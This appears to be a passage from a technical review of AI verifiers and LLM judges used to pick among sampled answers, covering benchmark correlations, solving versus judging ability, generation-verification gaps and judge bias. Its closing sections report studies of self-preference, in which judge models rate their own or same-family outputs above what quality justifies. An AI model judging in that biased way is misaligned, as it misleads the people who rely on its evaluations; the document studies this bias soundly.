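How much a second sample helps depends on the generator's pass rate and the verifier's pairwise accuracy, by the formula given earlier. On M-JudgeBench's same-model pairs, GPT-5 scores 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74%. If these accuracies held for a generator with a 50% pass rate, a second sample would add 3 to 4 percentage points with GPT-5 as the verifier and about 12 with Gemini.

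With more samples, pairwise accuracy is no longer enough. Consider two invented verifiers, each with a pairwise accuracy of 75%:

- Verifier A overrates a quarter of the wrong answers, scoring them above every correct answer. It ranks all other wrong answers below every correct one.
- Verifier B underrates a quarter of the correct answers, scoring them below every wrong answer. It ranks all other correct answers above every wrong one.

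With a pass rate of 40%, best-of-N gives these results:

| Samples | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 76% |
| 8 | 27% | 94% |

Once there are eight samples, Verifier A gives worse results than no verifier, because each additional sample raises the chance of drawing a wrong answer that it overrates. Verifier B succeeds as long as the samples include one correct answer that it doesn't underrate.

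A test with more than two answers per question can distinguish between these verifiers. Most of *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a text-only benchmark, uses one correct answer and three wrong ones. In that format, verifier A would score 42% and verifier B 75%, though four answers are still too few to reveal rare errors.

### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-N gains?

Three teams compared each verifier's benchmark score with its best-of-N results. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and approximate 95% confidence intervals.

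| Benchmark | Best-of-N test | Verifiers | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | MMMU-Pro, N = 8, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6 | 0.91 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| VL-RewardBench | MMMU-Pro, N = 8, Qwen2-VL-7B | 6 | 0.95 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Four tasks, N = 8, two generators each | 7 | Above 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.97 at a correlation of 0.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (text only) | Seven tasks, N = 16, one generator | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

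The intervals for the two image benchmarks are very wide because each team tested so few verifiers. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions also come from MMMU-Pro, which may have strengthened the correlation. The text-only result is much more precise. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the mathematics part of their benchmark predicted gains in mathematics and programming especially well, so a developer should look at the category closest to the intended use.

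A good judge can raise accuracy substantially. When GPT-4o chose among eight answers from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%. In both cases the judge was a stronger model than the generator and may have been able to solve many of the questions itself.

Evidence is mixed on whether step-level benchmarks predict how well a verifier chooses answers. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested two prompted models and three versions of VisualPRM, which ranked in the same order on VisualProcessBench as in best-of-eight selection. But a step-level benchmark cannot reflect the rule for combining step scores, and changing that rule shifted VisualPRM's best-of-eight accuracy by about five points. In the text-only comparison by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues described earlier,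 the verifier that was best at finding errors was the worst at choosing answers, by a small margin.

VisualPRM seems to be an exception to the correlation. It improves best-of-N for many generators, but Tu, Feng and colleagues report that it scored only 27.4% on VL-RewardBench, which they adapted by splitting answers into sentences and averaging the sentence scores. That low score is hard to trust, because the same table lists IXC-2.5-Reward at 33.8%, while *Learning What Matters* reports 66.2% for that model. The two figures for IXC-2.5-Reward add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one team had counted wrong choices as right, though this may be a coincidence.

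High correlations between benchmark scores and best-of-N results across a wide range of verifiers are also of limited help in choosing between two similar ones. If two verifiers are a few points apart on a benchmark, their best-of-N results could easily come out in the opposite order, especially with a different generator. A developer choosing between them would do better to test both on a saved set of answers from the generator they plan to use.

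## Whether better problem-solvers are better judges

If better problem-solvers were also better judges, a developer could choose a verifier by taking the model with the highest benchmark scores and prompting it to grade answers. Tu, Feng and colleagues tested this with five of the models they had used to choose among GPT-4o's answers. They compared each model's own accuracy on the questions with the accuracy of the answers it chose, averaged over four values of N. The table adds approximate 95% confidence intervals to their results.

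| Benchmark | Type of score | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Step | 0.003 | 0.996 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| MathVista | Step | 0.116 | 0.852 | −0.85 to 0.91 |
| MMStar | Outcome | 0.251 | 0.683 | −0.81 to 0.93 |
| MathVista | Outcome | 0.311 | 0.611 | −0.79 to 0.94 |

GPT-4o was the strongest solver of the five but did poorly with both types of score, while LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL ranked highest as step scorers. Tu, Feng and colleagues conclude that a better model is not necessarily a better judge.

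That is true of GPT-4o in this test, but five models are far too few to show that solving and judging are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if there is no real link. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so this test would miss a true correlation of 0.8 more often than not. The data also can't support the team's view that solving skill is more closely tied to outcome scoring than to step scoring.

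The judges' results were also within about three percentage points of each other, so chance could have changed their order. The team suggests that GPT-4o did badly because it overrates answers. In best-of-N, overrating does harm only if it pushes many answers to the top of the 1-to-5 scale, where their scores no longer distinguish them.

### Prompted judges and trained judges

In the VisualPRM experiments, InternVL2.5-78B answered 46.0% of questions correctly, averaged over seven benchmarks, and InternVL2.5-8B answered 32.8%. But when Wang, Gao and colleagues prompted the larger model to choose among eight answers from the smaller one, the smaller model's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Using VisualPRM, a trained verifier with 8 billion parameters, to choose instead raised it by 8.3 points.

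The larger model, like the smaller one, labeled most steps correct and gave most solutions similar scores. A model's ability to solve a question doesn't affect the score it gives someone else's solution if it labels every step correct.

Solving skill still seems to help somewhat with judging. For eight general models, the paper reports both average accuracy at answering questions and macro F1 at judging steps, where random guessing scores about 50.

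| Model | Questions answered correctly | Macro F1 at judging steps |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.5% | 50.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 48.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 51.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 60.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 62.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.81, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.97. This is much higher than in the ViLBench test, but the relationship is still loose. InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4o score within two points of each other as solvers but almost eight points apart as judges. Within the InternVL2.5 family, a 13-point rise in solving came with a rise of less than five points in judging.

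Training a model to solve problems does not necessarily make it a better judge. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista from 57.9% to 62.2%. But when the trained model chose among four answers from the original model, it was right 55.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the original model and 58.2% for a majority vote. A version trained both to answer and to verify reached 56.4% as a judge on MathVista, below voting. On MMMU it reached 49.9%, ahead of both voting (48.6%) and the model trained only to answer (45.8%).

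*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text-only models. Training them only to generate solutions did little to improve their verification and sometimes made it worse. Models trained to check their own solutions also became good at checking another model's.

### How the link depends on difficulty

The most detailed evidence that solving skill helps with judging comes from text-only questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They measured solving skill by the pass rate over 64 samples per question, and judging skill by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Random guessing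 gets a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Across all questions, better solvers were clearly better judges on average, and the relationship was nearly linear in mathematics and general knowledge. This relationship changed when the team sorted questions by difficulty, defined as the average pass rate of all 15 models.

| Questions | Average pass rate | Judging accuracy as the verifier's solving skill rises |
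|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% to 30% | Levels off near 65% in mathematics, flat in the other areas |
| Medium | 40% to 50% | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80% to 90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once solving skill passes about 90% |

Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers as questions got easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the question themselves and compare the result with the answer they are judging. If their own solution is wrong, they reject a correct answer. Mistakes of this kind appeared in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard questions, which makes them a major cause.

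This habit may also explain why difficulty had so little effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong answers. A verifier with a wrong reference solution will reject almost any answer that differs from it, including most of the other wrong ones. It will accept a wrong answer if the generator made the same mistake, such as missing the unlabelled gridline in the museum chart. Such shared misreadings could make a wrong reference solution more damaging for images than for text.

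Whether a stronger verifier is worth using also depends on how hard the questions are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers of mathematics answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest questions, where both models accepted most correct answers, and on the hardest, where neither judged well. At both extremes, verifying with either model raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

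*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of images, fits the overall trend. Two Qwen2.5-VL models answered questions about photographs, science and tables. An InternVL3 model judged each answer, and the generator tried again after a "No". The judges had 2, 8, 14 or 38 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally led to higher final accuracy. However, the experiment didn't measure the judges' solving skill, so the gains may have come partly from other abilities that improve with size, such as following the judging instructions.

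The wording of a judge's instructions can greatly affect its results. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked its own answers to the photograph questions, five versions of the prompt produced final accuracies from 47.2% to 52.4%, although the model's solving skill stayed the same. Accuracy varied by two points on the table questions and about half a point on the science questions, and no version was best on all three sets. A comparison of judges that uses one prompt may therefore partly measure which model the prompt suits.

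### Solving and judging the same question

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had text-only models solve problems and pick the better of two answers to each one. Models that solved more problems were better judges on average, though averages can hide what happens on individual questions. When the prompt included the correct answer, strong and weak models alike judged about 95% of pairs correctly. The team concludes that solving ability limits judging ability.

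But the models also misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved. By guessing, they would have misjudged 50%. Sun, Yu and colleagues call this the solve-to-judge gap. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly but did not work through the problem again when judging. It praised the steps of an answer that arrived at (2, 2) and rejected the answer with the right point.

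Some of the gap may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once will not always solve it again. But training narrowed the gap considerably. The team had Qwen2.5-7B solve each problem before judging, and trained it with reinforcement learning that gave half the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. They also tried each half of the reward alone.

| Training reward | Solved problems misjudged | Accuracy on pairs with one correct answer |
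|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge. Similarly, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions had not improved its choices. The combined reward worked best, which suggests that the original model contained knowledge that it did not use when judging.

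*Do Before You Judge*, by Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), also compares results averaged over a dataset with results on single questions. Eleven text models judged answers from three generally weaker ones. On each dataset, the models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. Judges also did much better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on those questions and 32.7 on the rest.

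That difference exaggerates the link. The questions a judge can answer tend to be easy, so the other models' answers to them are usually right. The judges also leaned towards accepting answers, calling 11 to 22 percentage points more of them correct than really were. A judge that accepted everything would also score higher on the easy questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was right:

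r(G, J | A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²))

Here G records whether the judge answers the question correctly, J whether its verdict is correct, and A whether the answer it judges is correct. If r(G, J) is 0.4 and r(G, A) and r(J, A) are both 0.5, the partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, is 0.2. The team calculated this partial correlation for 33 combinations of judge and dataset. It was below 0.3 in 25 of them and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight.

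A weak correlation on single questions is compatible with a substantial link between answering and judging, so Lin, Wei and colleagues go too far when they take it as a sign that judging is largely independent of answering. G and J are both yes-or-no variables, so their correlation can reach 1 only if both are "yes" equally often. If a judge answers 90% of questions correctly and gives correct verdicts on 70%, the ordinary correlation cannot exceed 0.51, even if every correct verdict is on a question it answered correctly.

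Models that solve more problems can be better judges even if solving a particular question doesn't make a model more likely to judge it correctly. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 questions and judges 70 correctly, while another solves 80 and judges 80 correctly. The second model might have judged correctly 64 of the 80 questions it solved and 16 of the 20 it did not, which is 80% in both cases. Knowing whether it solved a question would then not help predict whether its verdict on that question was correct. In practice, the link between solving a question and judging it correctly seems to be somewhere between absent and perfect, so benchmark scores are a reasonable way to shortlist judges but a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

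Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) found a larger difference on single questions with newer models. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, they asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to find the first error in solutions to 800 mathematics problems. The models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on problems they had solved than on those they had not. But this comparison does not account for whether the solution contained an error. The models recognised 73% to 97% of the correct solutions and located the first error in only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. Leniency on easy problems could therefore produce much of the difference. Some of the failures may also be numbering mistakes, as in one case where GPT-4 described the right error but gave a step number one too high.

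Lin, Wei and colleagues gave the judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average and took it above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. The judge then repeats its own mistakes more consistently, so a higher correlation does not by itself mean better judging. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved verdicts only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions.

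If a verifier accepts only samples that match its own answer, the system can return a correct answer only when the verifier has already found it. Returning the verifier's answer directly would then be simpler. A verifier is more useful if it can identify a correct answer that it would not have produced.

### The generation-verification gap

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe the generation-verification gap as positive when correct solutions are hard to produce but relatively easy to check. One way to measure the gap is to use the same model as generator and verifier and calculate the verifier gain.

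In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) separate three kinds of gap that other researchers often discuss under one name:

- A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check is easy.
- A factual gap exists when a model recognises a fact that it cannot recall.
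- An aesthetic gap exists when a model can tell that one text or picture is better than another but cannot produce work of that quality.

The gap in image descriptions is most like the factual one. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on the wall of a room that had none, but correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock in the image. According to the paper, word associations can outweigh what the picture shows in a long description, and a specific question reduces their influence. On 500 photographs, having the model check its own captions cut the share with an invented object from 49% to 36%.

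Davidson and colleagues studied how the factual gap arises by training eight open text models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the original facts much faster than the ability to verify them. The team then trained the models on new answers for some of the facts. The models produced only the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. A verifier in that state could easily give an outdated answer a high score.

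They found a similar gap in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it rejected its own wrong answers equally well, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because the altered scores were not GPT 5.4's own mistakes.

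On visual reasoning, the gap can be reversed. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six vision-language models answer 754 geometry questions and choose among four of their own answers to each. All except Qwen2-VL-2B had been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

| Model | Single answer | Own choice among four | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
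| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 61.9% |

The three weakest solvers gained from judging their own answers, while the three strongest did slightly or much worse than with a single answer. Voting helped all six. Poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain VLAA-Thinker-3B's drop of almost 17 points, since even a random choice should have come close to the single-answer result. Its training may have left it unable to follow the judging prompt properly.

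When Wu, Li and colleagues also hid the image from the judges, the two VLAA-Thinker models did better and the other four did slightly worse, though the paper reports that the judges did better without it. A more general reason for the small gains may be that geometry answers, unlike factorizations, are not much easier to check than to find. To verify an angle or a length, a model usually has to read the diagram and redo the reasoning, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

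## How the source of the answers affects the judge

The same judge can be useful with one generator and nearly useless with another. Zhou and colleagues had each of their 15 text models judge answers from all 15. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the true negative rate (the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects) only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and the true positive rate only on problems that every generator had got right at least once.

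### Errors from weak and strong generators

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Nearly all verifiers rejected fewer errors from stronger generators, in all three subject areas. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning models, with a 235-billion-parameter model and with different prompts. Generator strength had less effect on how verifiers judged correct answers. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of the correct answers from any generator, and close to 100% from the strongest ones.

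Their explanation is that strong generators make more coherent mistakes. A strong model that overlooks a case early on will reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but ends in a wrong answer. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. When the team had a separate language model look for such errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

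The fall from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect of the generator's strength. The judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and judges tend to accept answers that resemble their own. Mistakes in the answer keys would also lower the measured rate for strong generators, because a right answer marked as wrong counts against the judge that accepts it. But verifiers from other families showed the same pattern, so the similarity between the two Qwen models can't be the whole explanation.

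The formula for the accuracy of accepted answers shows how much these rates matter. In the table, the true negative rates are measured, and the pass rates and true positive rates are assumed.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 95% |
| True negative rate | 68% | 17% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 65% | 73% |
| Verifier gain | 25 points | 3 points |

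Some of this difference would occur even if the judge were equally good on both generators' answers, because a generator that is usually right leaves fewer errors to remove. If the judge had kept its rates of 90% and 68% with the strong generator, the gain would have been 17 points. The strong generator's higher pass rate therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 22-point drop, and the judge's poorer performance on its answers accounts for about 14.

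These measurements come from text-only questions. The VisualPRM results on images are roughly consistent with them. The three generators with the lowest pass rates gained 8 to 9 points, and the other three gained 4 to 6. However, higher pass rates alone could explain the smaller gains, and the experiment did not measure how often the verifier missed each generator's errors.

### Can a weaker generator catch up?

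If a judge helps weak generators more, it should narrow the gap between weak and strong ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the judge and 64 answers per problem, measuring the average accuracy of the answers it accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before verification and by 2.5 points after it, so verification closed 75.7% of the gap. Over the complete sets of problems, verification closed less of the gap between a weak and a strong model, mostly 30% to 50%.

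The gains were largest for weak-to-medium generators. With strong generators, replacing the small judge Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o made little difference because both judges missed more of the errors. Neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. A larger judge also added little on very easy and very hard questions, so it is most worthwhile for a weak-to-medium generator on questions of medium difficulty.

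Zhou and colleagues also report a case in which a weak generator with a strong judge matched a strong generator alone and used fewer tokens. Token count does not fully measure the computation used, because a large judge takes more computation per token than a small generator.

These results seem to conflict with those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two teams measured different probabilities. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they resampled against unit tests. They measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the table above, the judge accepts 32% of the weak generator's wrong answers and 83% of the strong one's. Yet 35% of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 27% of the strong one's,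 because the weak generator produces many more wrong answers.

The teams also made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues gave both generators a judge, while Stroebl and colleagues compared a weak model that had a verifier with a strong model that had none. With unlimited attempts, the weak model wins the second comparison only if

TPR / FPR > [pₛ / (1 − pₛ)] / [p_w / (1 − p_w)]

where pₛ and p_w are the pass rates of the strong and weak models, and TPR and FPR are the verifier's true and false positive rates on the weak model's answers. For pass rates of 70% and 40%, the right-hand side is 3.5. The judge in the table has a ratio of only 2.8, which is why the weak generator reaches 65% and not 70%. If the judge rejected 75% of the wrong answers instead of 68%, the weak generator would overtake. Catching up is much easier when the two models start close together. For pass rates of 80%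 and 70%, a ratio of 1.7 is enough.

The type of verifier also matters. A unit test checks only a program's output for certain inputs, so a wrong program's coherence doesn't affect whether it passes. Most of the effect in the programming study came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A judge that reads the program has other evidence. Stroebl and colleagues asked for particular naming styles, comments and line lengths. They found that, for every model, wrong programs that passed the tests followed these instructions less well than correct programs did. A language model might therefore catch some of these wrong programs, although the study did not try this.

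### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues studied how the relationship between generator and judge affects verification. They used 37 text models and nine sets of tasks, including Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics and factual questions. In the main comparison, each of 21 post-trained models judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families.

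| Who wrote the answers | False positive rate in judges that solve more problems | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | Higher | Smallest, and no larger for better solvers |
| Another model in its family | Higher | Slightly larger |
| A model from another family | Slightly lower | Largest |

Measuring only accuracy would have hidden this problem, because the better solvers were generally more accurate judges. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, so a judge can be accurate by accepting them all. If 90% of the answers are right, that judge is 90% accurate but doesn't help choose among them.

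To test whether similarity was the cause, the team converted solutions from 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured how close the lists were. The more similar the generator's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and between model families. Between families, greater similarity also meant a smaller verifier gain. The team found the same trends when it measured similarity by how probable the text was.

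The advantage of judging another family's answers may partly reflect generator strength. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from generators weaker than itself, whose errors are easier to spot and whose lower pass rates leave more room for improvement. A cleaner test would keep the generator fixed and compare its verdicts on its own answers with those of equally capable judges from other families.

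Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which raised their average solving accuracy by 8.2% and 35.4% respectively. After training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but they became better at judging other model families' answers. The decline in self-verification is also hard to interpret, because the training changed the answers as well as the judge. The improvement on other families' answers is clearer evidence of better judging.

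The gains also varied by task. They were largest in mathematics, Sudoku and a logic task called 3SAT, and smaller on questions that required factual knowledge. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules far more easily than it can fill one in, but it usually has to know a fact already in order to check it.

### Checking already done while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

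In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 draft answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. It can recognise 20 of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. If it judges the drafts in a separate round, it accepts 80, of which 60 are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. If it instead corrects those 20 errors while solving, it submits 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A separate round of judging then adds nothing, because the model cannot recognise the remaining errors. It accepts all of its wrong answers, although its ability to judge has not changed.

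This explanation is plausible, but counting phrases doesn't show that the checks corrected anything. The two newer families also differ from the older ones in strength and training, so with only four families it is hard to isolate the effect of checking.

The evidence that visible checking helps on images is weak. Wu and colleagues used a GPT-4o model to identify answers in which a vision-language model backtracked or checked its work, often called "aha moments". For each of five models, they report the highest accuracy of such answers under any selection method. This was about 3 to 5 points above the model's overall accuracy on the geometry questions under the same method for three models, and the same or slightly lower for the other two. Reporting only the highest figure probably makes the checks look more useful than they were, but models may also check more often when a question is hard,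 which would make the checks look less useful.

### Vision-language models as their own judges

Wu and colleagues compared majority voting with showing a model all of its own answers at once and letting it choose one. The earlier table shows their results with four samples on 754 geometry questions. They also tried eight samples, and repeated both tests on 1,000 questions from MathVista for the five models trained with reinforcement learning. Voting did better in 19 of 21 comparisons. The two exceptions were both on geometry with four samples, and voting trailed by less than half a point in each.

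Voting's lead varied widely. On MathVista with four samples, R1-VL-2B scored 52.7% with voting and 39.2% when it chose the answer itself. For VL-Rethinker-7B, the figures were 75.4% and 75.0%. More samples did not always improve the models' own choices. On geometry, VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy when it chose the answer fell from 27.5% with four samples to 23.5% with eight, while its accuracy with voting rose from 46.4% to 48.3%. The team attributes the poor results of the two VLAA-Thinker models to their tendency to solve the question again when asked to judge.

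This experiment shows that these models were poor at choosing among their own answers. It had no outside judge for comparison, so it doesn't show that they were worse with their own answers than with other models'. Zhu and colleagues used InternVL3 models to judge answers from Qwen2.5-VL and report consistent improvements over a single answer, but a single answer is easier to beat than a vote. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, voting also beat an external verifier for all three open generators on MathVista. Voting's lead over self-verification on that benchmark may therefore be due as much to the strength of voting as to any bias in the judges.

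The same study also tested self-refinement, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it until it finds nothing more to fix. Compared with a single step-by-step answer, this raised accuracy on MathVista from 84.8% to 89.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65.9% to 73.0% for GPT-4o mini. The three open models lost 2 to 4 points. Stronger models seem able to benefit from their own criticism, at least when they can use it to write a new answer. Lu and colleagues' results do not rule this out, since they concern self-verification, where a model can only accept or reject an answer. The MathVista differences are between 4 and 15 questions each, so the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

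### Does hiding the image help?

Wu and colleagues say in their introduction that models judge their own answers better without the image, but only two of the six models did so in the geometry test described earlier. They later say only that this sometimes happens, which fits their results better. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they hid the image from the judge.

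| Model | Geometry, 4 samples | Geometry, 8 samples | MathVista, 4 samples | MathVista, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | −0.7 | – | – | – |
| R1-VL-2B | −0.7 | −1.0 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| R1-VL-7B | −0.7 | +0.4 | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | +4.1 | +4.5 | +1.8 | −3.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | +1.9 | +0.6 | −7.3 | −4.3 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 |

Across all 21 comparisons, hiding the image helped in ten, hurt in ten and made no difference in one, and the average change was less than 0.1 points. The results do not support the claim that judges do better without the image.

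It is still surprising that removing the image reduced accuracy so little, since a judge that checked answers against the picture should do clearly worse without it. This is possibly because the judge was given all the candidates together. Their text usually describes the figure, and the judge could favour the most common answer without needing the image. There is another possible explanation for the VLAA-Thinker models on geometry. If their problem was that they solved the question again instead of judging the answers, hiding the figure may have made solving harder and led them to judge instead. This second explanation does not account for the 7-billion-parameter version's large loss of accuracy on MathVista, where the questions are more varied.

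Other judges depend heavily on the image. The step verifier in *Grounding the Score* did much worse without it, as did the untrained judge that Kumar and colleagues tested. Many of Kumar and colleagues' examples, however, concerned edited pictures, which are almost impossible to judge without seeing them. The result from Wu and colleagues therefore seems to apply to a few small models judging their own answers, not to vision-language judges in general.

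### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than the quality justifies. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* presents an early method for measuring it in text summaries. A model scores its own summary and another model's from one to five, and the method calculates the other summary's share of the total. If GPT-4 gives 3.0 to its own summary and 2.0 to one by Claude 2, the Claude summary's share is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

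A share below one half does not prove bias, because GPT-4's summary may have been better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model compared with a much weaker one may correctly prefer its own output every time. Newer studies therefore compare a judge's rating of its own answer with other judges' ratings of the same answer.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measured how much vision-language models favor their own image captions. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures, and all 12 scored every caption. The team first adjusted for how high each judge's scores tended to be and how widely they varied. For each model's captions, they then calculated how many standard deviations the model's own score was above the average over all judges.

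All 12 models rated their own captions above that average. If there were no bias and each model were equally likely to fall above or below it, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The largest value was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. The maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3, so most of the disagreement about that model's captions came from its own high score. But a large value on this scale can correspond to a small difference in the original scores if the other judges agree closely. Captions also have no single right answer, so the bias might be weaker on questions where a judge can verify the result.

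Researchers disagree about why judges favour their own text. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability, and that this usually includes their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were about equally familiar to the judge. Among the most familiar quarter, its measure of self-preference was 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, where a value above 1 indicates bias. Familiarity thus leaves much of the programming bias unexplained. The programming bias was stronger, at 1.88, for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

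Hiding which model wrote an answer may do little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own, so the study describes the bias as an affinity for a kind of output rather than recognition of the author.

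Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found the opposite on a task without right answers, where models judged selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. The two studies are compatible if the bias comes partly from the writing, since a bare selection has no style for a judge to favour. The labels are a separate source of bias, which a developer can remove by leaving them out.

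According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse (Yang, Hu and colleagues, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026).

### What self-preference means for choosing an answer

Self-preference does less harm in best-of-N than these studies might suggest, because a model that judges only its own answers may give them all the same bonus, which does not affect their ranking. The more serious problem is that the model can make the same mistake when it answers and when it judges, such as missing the unlabelled gridline in the museum chart. This may be one reason GPT-4o did poorly in ViLBench, where it chose among its own answers.

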